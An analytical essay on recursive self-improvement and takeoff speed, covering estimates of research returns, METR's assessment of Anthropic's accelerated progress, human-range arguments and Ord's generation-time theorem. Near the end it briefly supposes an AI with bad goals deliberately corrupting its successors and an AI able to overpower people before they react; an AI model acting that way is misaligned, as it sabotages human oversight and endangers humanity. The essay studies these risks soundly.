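Most central estimates of the returns to research, r, for AI and related software fall between about 0.8 and 3.5, and the margins of error usually include 1. If AI did all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress would speed up with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1, so these estimates don't settle which would happen. More direct evidence on whether progress is speeding up came in 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the yearly rate of progress is not constant, but we learn little about r from it.

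### Chess, image recognition and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. Output is measured by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and a gain of about 100 rating points counts as a doubling. Input is the number of tests of proposed changes completed each day. With 255 measurements of output between 2013 and 2024, Erdil and colleagues could fit Jones's equation directly, allowing for random fluctuations and for jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network.

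The estimates for the other four fields use only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measure input by counting the authors who published on the subject. They start from a wide range of values for r, about 0.03 to 37, and narrow it with that single observation.

| Software | Improvement in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | yes |
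| Image recognition | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | yes |
| Reinforcement learning (training data needed) | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | yes |
| Logic-problem solvers | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | no |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | yes |

The one range that excludes 1 is poorly supported. Erdil and colleagues had no direct figure for how fast logic-problem solvers had improved. They estimated it from the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law and another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

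The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish this gives 55/23, or about 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the full analysis. The shortcut works only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, which hadn't happened for Stockfish. If r is 0.83 and testing keeps growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth should eventually drop to about 19% a year. A program can therefore improve very quickly for a decade even though r is below 1. Estimates of r for AI could be badly wrong for the same reason, since researchers often have nothing better than the shortcut.

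The chess result would imply only a gradual slowdown, though. The fitted values of λ and β are about 0.39 and 0.48. If AI research followed the same equation, with AI supplying the input, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first.

It is also hard to know whose work to count. The figures for image recognition imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months while efficiency doubled every nine. If only the people working on the best systems mattered, and their number doubled every six months, r would be about 0.7. If the right group to count was broader and doubled every 18 months, r would be 2. In a young field, a narrow group often grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

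The same problem affects the low estimate of r for the whole economy, about 0.3. Erdil and colleagues found that American productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. From these data alone, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. We have other reasons to think research raises productivity, but the uncertainty in the estimate weakens the comparison between AI and the rest of the economy.

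### From older software to AI researchers

Eth and Davidson used these results to estimate r for the software behind a future AI that could do all AI research. They treated image recognition, which had an r of 1.4, as the most relevant of the five fields. They also made a rougher comparison with algorithms in general, where the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4.

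The estimates mostly cover training efficiency, so they omit other improvements that multiply with it, such as better fine-tuning after the main training or software that lets a model use tools. They also omit new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, and adjusted their range upward to 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2, because past improvements had relied on a growing supply of computing power and they were asking what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

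This range is a judgement, not a statistical margin of error, and it depends more on the adjustments than on the data. Starting from 1.4, applying both upward adjustments in full and then the downward one would give 2.8, while applying only the downward one would give 0.7.

Values of r within the final range also have very different consequences. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and λ is 1. After a year, efficiency has grown 13-fold if r is 0.5, about 46-fold if r is 0.7 and about 4,000-fold if r is 1. If r is 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after three and a half months.

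In their 2025 paper on automated AI research, Davidson and colleagues estimated about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating. Their estimate for the feedback from producing more chips was about 80%.

A later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), examines whether r for software has to be above 1. In its model, progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

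A simplified calculation, which leaves out most of their model, helps to explain how 5% could make a difference. Suppose r is 0.9 for software, so that doubling the amount of AI labour brings 0.9 doublings of software efficiency. On its own, this loop gradually slows down. Now suppose AI also supplies 5% of the inputs to chip research, where r is about 5. The same doubling of AI labour then brings another 0.25 doublings of computing power per dollar. The total is 1.15, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. If r for software were 0.5, the total would be 0.75, and growth would slow down even with the contribution from chips. The calculation also ignores the time it takes to manufacture new chips.

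The model includes bottlenecks, but they don't change the result if AI learns to do the remaining tasks quickly enough. A sceptic like Thorstad would dispute that AI will learn them that quickly.

### The cost of measuring efficiency

All these estimates concern how efficiently software can do a task, not how intelligent it is. An r above 1 is therefore evidence for Ord's labour explosion, but we need a further argument to infer an explosion of intelligence.

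In image recognition, for example, the data measure the computing power needed to *train* a program to a fixed level of accuracy. A population of AI researchers grows when each one needs less computing power to *run*. Developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models, but nobody knows how many additional copies of the old model a larger one is worth.

New abilities are even harder to include. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold a conversation and giving it a convenient interface. This made it far more useful, but Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to say how many doublings of efficiency the improvement was equal to. They count a new ability as one doubling if it increases the AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This makes sense when more work can make up for worse work. But if the existing system can't solve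 a problem however many copies work on it, no increase in efficiency is equivalent to the ability to solve it.

Eth and Davidson think new abilities have probably contributed more to AI's usefulness than efficiency has. If so, the studies rely on a guess for the more important part of progress, since they measure only efficiency precisely. The true r could well be higher than the measured value, because developers can choose whichever kind of improvement helps most, but we can't check this with data on efficiency.

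### Are copies as good as colleagues?

The empirical half of *Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, argues that the evidence from machine learning makes strong growth assumptions plausible. It also develops a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur. Much depends on how the amount of research grows with effective computing power, or effective compute for short. We can write this as

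research labour ∝ (effective compute)^γ

The default assumption is that γ is 1, so that twice the effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers. With a fixed supply of chips, growth accelerates only if γ × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.4, as in image recognition, γ has to be above about 0.7. If γ were 0.5, four times as many copies would do only twice as much research, and r would have to be above 2.

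Critics object that a second copy of an AI system has the same blind spots as the original, whereas a second person would bring different ideas, training and experience. Doubling a model's thinking time also doesn't make its answers twice as good, because each equal gain in accuracy often requires multiplying the computing power again.

Kirk-Giannini answered that the comparison with accuracy is misleading, because copies would work on many different tasks instead of one. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could learn new things and specialise, as engineers do. A company that has already hired the best people has to accept weaker ones as it grows, and copying avoids this problem.

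This is a good answer for the first few copies, and perhaps the first thousand. It is less convincing for a million, because their lack of variety could matter much more than the quality of each additional recruit. If the original tends to settle for its first idea, all the copies might make the same mistake. Developers could train the copies differently from one another, but this would use some of the computing power that the copies need.

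Some research also has to happen in order. If ten experiments take a week each, and each depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks however many researchers are available. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether we can infer an explosion from historical growth rates. Those rates already reflect some duplicated work, since human researchers get in each other's way too. But they come from a workforce that grew gradually, while the first automated researchers might multiply it a thousandfold in a short time.

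### Does research need more computing power?

Software improved while the computing power available for experiments was also growing very quickly. Estimates that count only researchers may therefore overstate their contribution, since some of the gains may have come from more and larger experiments. In the image recognition example, if computing power for experiments doubled every six months and mattered as much as the number of researchers, the combined input would have doubled about every eight months instead of every 13, and r would be about 0.9 instead of 1.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists limited computing power, limited data and diminishing returns as factors that could slow software progress.

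Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If a system as large as GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. They add that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. They also argue that, with almost unlimited labour, AI systems could look for mistakes before an experiment begins, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

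They also acknowledge that diminishing returns might be steeper than in the past if the stock of chips is fixed, even if experiments come to need less compute. Whenever computing power grew, researchers could try methods that worked only at the new scale, where the easiest improvements had not yet been found. Without more chips, they would no longer gain new easy improvements this way.

A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let

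research input = (labour)^½ × (number of useful experiments)^½

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If useful experiments also need only half as much compute, the number of experiments doubles too, so research input doubles despite the fixed hardware. But if the only useful experiments are the largest ones the hardware allows, their number stays the same. Research input then rises by only 41%, and an r of 1.4 has the effect of an r of 0.7.

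So a lot depends on whether small experiments remain a good guide to large models. OpenAI's success in predicting some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models is evidence that they can. But it is easier to predict how a known method will perform with more computing power than to find out which of many new methods will still work at a large scale. The formula also rests on the optimistic assumption that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If more thinking can't replace experiments beyond some point, progress will eventually be limited by how many experiments the chips can run.

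Better judgement about which experiments to run would help too. Halving the number of experiments AI researchers need to reach a given conclusion would have the same effect in the formula as doubling the number of useful experiments. This gain is limited, since even a perfect researcher needs some experiments.

Having good ideas is also a separate skill from choosing good experiments. AI might speed up most of the work on a new method while contributing few of the ideas behind it, and the people who have those ideas would then become the bottleneck.

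### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

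METR measured the company's progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

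The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not extend to more complex work. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

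METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, so AI is making research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect, but AI is still some way from doing the research by itself.

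A faster pace doesn't require a high r. Suppose AI doubles a company's research input once, and the input then goes back to growing by 50% a year, as before. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, progress that had been steady doubles at once, then falls to about 1.5 times the old rate after one year and 1.3 times after two. This happens whatever the value of r, so more research brings faster progress for a while even when ideas are getting harder to find very quickly.

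The value of r matters when better software keeps adding to the research input. We can't estimate it from METR's single comparison of two periods, because we would have to track both AI's contribution and the resulting progress long enough to see whether the gains sustain themselves.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. The lack of an obvious bottleneck is some evidence for continued acceleration, but bottlenecks in the tasks people still do may become obvious only after AI has taken over the other tasks.

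There is also disagreement about when the change became significant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### When the rate itself changes

If the pace at Anthropic really doubled, anyone who had assumed a constant yearly rate was wrong by a factor of two within about a year. They could say that one constant rate has replaced another, as when an economy moves to a faster growth path. Someone who expects hyperbolic growth could equally call the doubling the start of a continuing acceleration.

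The assumption of constant relative growth *per unit of research* fits this evidence much better. If AI is now doing a substantial part of the research, that assumption predicts faster yearly progress. It would have been harder to defend if AI had greatly increased the amount of useful research and the pace had stayed the same. But the doubling doesn't confirm it, since a fixed absolute gain from each unit of research would also have led to faster progress.

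Constant yearly growth could also return because people want it. Eth and Davidson suggest that society might put obstacles in the way when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Policymakers could even aim for a constant rate. In that case, growth could stay constant without r being exactly 1, because regulation would compensate.

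Some forecasters build continuing acceleration into their models. In one version of the 2025 model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling of METR's time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to ten times the first, so if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Critics such as the blogger titotal objected that the data gave little support for this curve, and METR's analysis in March 2025 had found that an exponential fitted better. Progress has been faster since then, and Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This makes acceleration more plausible, but it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time or that the pattern continues without limit.

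*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of growth, so even a perfect measurement of r over a limited range can neither establish an explosion nor rule one out. Suppose r is 2 for the first ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold increase, and 0.5 after that. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take 3.3 years, and the tenth takes only 16 days. Someone who had measured r correctly up to that point and assumed it would stay at 2 would expect efficiency to become infinite within another six weeks, but the next ten doublings would take about 55 years.

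The opposite can happen too, if a new approach makes improvements easier to find after a long period of diminishing returns. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against it, but he thinks this evidence is limited because tiny differences near 1 determine the long-run outcome, and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. He suggests also looking at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. AI companies already know how long they take to train each new model, and Ord proposes that governments might require the leading ones to report it.

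## Does fast takeoff need constant relative growth?

Constant relative growth doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff could happen without it. AI research might run many times faster, with the same pattern of progress compressed into less time, or the gap between an ordinary person and a genius might be small enough for steady gains to cross it in months. Some philosophers argue that much less growth than Good imagined would be nearly as dangerous. All these arguments depend on assumptions about how far AI has to go, or how long the faster pace would last.

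### Why a constant percentage isn't enough

A thousandfold gain takes centuries at 2% growth a year, and an economy that keeps growing at 3% a year never takes off by Christiano's definition. The resources behind AI grow much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year.

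Even if this rate continued, it would not produce a fast takeoff. If an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, tenfold annual growth brings one such advance every three years, and four of them take twelve years. That is too slow for even a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's timescale.

Steady growth could still transform society. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall about fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it could happen even if the best AI systems never became more capable than they are now.

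AI could also overtake people without constant relative growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that if "singularity" only means the moment AI surpasses human intelligence, growth up to that moment can be linear or even slower. A fast takeoff also requires rapid progress after that moment, which could happen in several ways.

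### The same curve, ten times faster

The simplest way to get a fast takeoff without constant relative growth is a speed-up. Suppose that with only human researchers, AI capability would follow some curve A(t), and that AI's help changes this to A(10t). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that each year would then bring a decade of ordinary progress, along with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even though the shape of the curve hasn't changed.

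According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. If we treat this as linear growth of 37.5 points a year, a tenfold speed-up raises the rate to 375 points a year.

| Rating | Years at the original pace | Years at ten times the pace | Gain over the next year at the faster pace |
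|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| 1675 | 10 | 1 | 22% |
| 2050 | 20 | 2 | 18% |
| 2425 | 30 | 3 | 15% |
| 2800 | 40 | 4 | |

The percentage gain falls every year, yet the programs pass through the whole range in four years. The percentages mean little, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. But whichever measure of chess ability we use, the program that would have arrived in year 40 arrives in year 4.

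Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on how long human researchers would need to get from human-level to far superhuman AI. A tenfold speed-up would cut thirty years of work to three, but three hundred years of work would still take thirty.

A lasting speed-up is also hard to achieve, because past progress relied on growing research input. If research input normally grows by 50% a year and AI multiplies it by ten once, Jones's equation with λ = 1 gives about 4.4 years' worth of ordinary progress in the first year and about two in the second. The pace then drifts back to normal, as it does after a single doubling of input, leaving progress about 5.7 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. To keep progress ten times as fast, research input would need ten years' worth of its normal growth every year, an almost 58-fold annual increase.

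So a plain speed-up doesn't require constant relative growth in capability. Making it permanent would require enormous growth in research, but a temporary speed-up would require much less, and several years of progress in one year might be enough to cause serious trouble.

### A narrow human range

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a chart he often draws in lectures. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line, with the last two very close together. Yudkowsky argues that their brains are similar in design, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are like minor adjustments to an engine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

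The essay is mainly about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's, but people have also used the chart to argue that AI will pass through the human range very quickly. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the width of this range affects how much time we have between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

The argument for fast takeoff doesn't depend on constant relative growth. Suppose a mouse's intelligence is 10, a chimpanzee's is 50, an ordinary person's is 100 and Einstein's is 102, and AI gains five units every year. AI would take ten years to get from the chimpanzee to the ordinary person, and less than five months to get from there to Einstein. People who notice only differences between humans would see that last step as a sudden leap.

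But with the same steady growth, AI would take more than 18 years after passing Einstein to reach superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, which is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse. On this scale, that is a score of 194. A narrow human range therefore explains how genius-level AI could arrive suddenly, but getting far beyond that level quickly requires something more, such as research that speeds up once AI can do it.

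The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has real ones. The argument compares two distances, so it needs at least an interval scale. Yudkowsky measures distance by differences in brain design, but we have no way to convert a year of AI progress into those units.

AI Impacts distinguishes cognitive performance from the effort needed to build a machine that performs at a given level. The human range often looks wide when measured by performance. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

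For takeoff, it is more relevant to measure intelligence by the effort needed to develop it. On this measure, each unit of effort adds the same amount of intelligence by definition, so steady gains are no longer a substantial assumption. Whether takeoff is fast then depends on how much effort it takes to get from an ordinary person's intelligence to Einstein's, and the similarity of their brains is only weak evidence that it takes little.

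AI Impacts argues that we should expect people's abilities to differ however hard it is to improve a brain, because every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which probably impair thinking. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person can have much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that it is easy to improve an AI from the first level to the second.

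We can avoid the problem of scale by looking at how many years AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks. AI Impacts collected these examples:

| Game | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo 1300 to world champion | about 40 years |
| Go | most of the range from beginner to top professional | about 25 years |
| Checkers | respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
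| *Jeopardy!* | lower champion level to above the world champion | 2 or 3 years |

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, uses the chess record to question whether Einstein-level AI would soon follow ordinary human-level AI. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets the same evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which he sees as appealing to common sense. The games are good evidence that AI won't necessarily cross the range of human ability quickly just because human brains are similar in design. But they are a poor guide to how long that takes with modern methods, and most of them are board games.

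Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village-idiot level to apparent Einstein level. He added that the time taken so far was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024. A recent result in mathematics supports this part of his reply. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among AI's recent achievements. If AI was at the level of an ordinary person in 2024, it took only about two years to progress from there to solving a problem that the world's best specialists had been unable to solve.

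AI has progressed less dramatically in other abilities, and because its abilities are so uneven, there may be no single date when it crosses the human range.

Yudkowsky also argues from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nowhere near 10% of our impact on the world. A small improvement in AI design might similarly produce a huge jump in what AI can do, without steady compounding beforehand. He expected economic growth to remain ordinary until AI suddenly overwhelmed humanity.

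Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness and should therefore improve it more smoothly. The fairly regular growth of time horizons since 2019 supports Christiano's view so far, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has yet to reach.

### Would less growth be nearly as dangerous?

Thorstad attacks the demanding hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weaker version, which still predicts a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but predicts less growth. They consider this version better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety, and argue that the usual objections are less effective against it.

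*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk about the same criticisms, takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but says it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Ord gives several reasons why faster AI research could be dangerous, and they help to test whether the weak version is nearly as worrying:

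- AI capabilities may advance faster than safety research, deliberation within companies and society's understanding of what is happening. If society needs two years to respond to a warning sign, a tenfold speed-up means that AI makes twenty years' worth of ordinary progress in the meantime.
- Larger jumps between one model and the next remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.
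- A leading company can pull far ahead of its rivals. A six-month lead becomes equivalent to five years of ordinary progress if everyone's research runs ten times as fast.
- A single AI system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

The first three dangers depend on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people respond. The fourth could arise without any speed-up, as long as AI systems do enough of the work on their successors. None of the four requires constant relative growth, and a burst of progress lasting a couple of years could be enough for all of them.

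Kirk-Giannini and Davidson therefore have a good case, at least if AI is already powerful when the burst begins. The weak version is less worrying in one respect, because a system only somewhat better than people would be less able to overpower everyone before they could react. It also doesn't support the original argument for a fast takeoff, since someone could accept all four dangers and still agree with Thorstad that AI won't quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

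### Generation time and infinite growth

Unlike the dangers above, growth to infinity by a finite date depends on the loop of self-improvement. In an equation such as dA/dt = A², every tiny gain in capability immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. The table compares the equation with a version in which each round of the loop takes a year and adds A² to capability.

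| Years | Gains help immediately | Gains help once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 2 | | 6 |
| 3 | | 42 |
| 4 | | 1,806 |
| 5 | | 3,263,442 |

The yearly version never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite time and each adds a finite amount. It still grows much faster than exponentially. In the fifth year, capability doubles almost eleven times, or about once every five weeks. The doubling time can therefore shrink even though the generation time stays at one year.

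Ord's theorem states exactly when growth becomes infinite. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth round and Aₙ the level of capability after it. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total.
2. Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the second fails, capability stays below some limit however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time and capability passes every level. Large gains can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly, but if it shrinks quickly enough, the gains don't have to grow.

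Two of Ord's examples show that this has little to do with speed in the ordinary sense. Suppose capability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

- In the first example, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, but after four rounds, or just over two years, it is a number with 620 digits.
- In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability becomes infinite after about 101 years. It takes almost nine years to reach 10, and a day before the end it is still only about 1,000.

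Most people would call the first example the faster takeoff, even though only the second leads to infinity. The theorem is a strong objection to predictions of infinite growth, but the case for a fast takeoff never needed them. Even Kurzweil, who is associated with the singularity, didn't expect infinite growth. Ord quotes his remark that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

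The generation time almost certainly has a minimum. Ord points out that improving the software around a model can take seconds, while better training takes months and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones kept pace. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, adds that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily bring the next one sooner. Checking that a new system works may even take more resources.

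### From human speed to machine speed

In Ord's scenario, each round improves AI by a constant factor while the generation time shrinks to a minimum, so takeoff has distinct phases. The table illustrates these phases with a factor of two and a minimum generation time of six weeks, counted as 1.5 months.

| Phase | Time for each round | Length of phase | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | 3 years | 8 |
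| Acceleration | 6, 3 and then 1.5 months | 10.5 months | 64 |
| Machine-speed exponential | 1.5 months | 12 months | 16,384 |
| Plateau | 1.5 months | indefinite | close to a ceiling |

During the acceleration, growth is faster than exponential. If the generation time could keep halving, capability would become infinite a year after the acceleration began. The minimum generation time prevents this, and growth settles at a new constant rate of eight doublings a year instead of one. Relative growth per year is therefore constant in two phases, before AI takes over the research and after the generation time reaches its minimum. Relative growth per generation is constant through all three phases before the plateau.

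The assumption about each round matters most in the third phase. In this example, a thousandfold gain takes 21 months from the start of the acceleration. If instead each round after capability reaches 64 adds only 32, the same amount as the last round of the acceleration, growth becomes linear and the same gain takes almost 33 years. The two cases are identical until capability reaches 64, so nobody could tell from the acceleration alone which one would follow.

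The height of the ceiling matters just as much. Ord warns against assuming that self-improvement would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, since today's kinds of chips, neural networks or training data might impose a much lower ceiling. If the ceiling in this example were 100, AI would have hardly any room left to improve by the time it had gone through the whole acceleration and reached machine speed.
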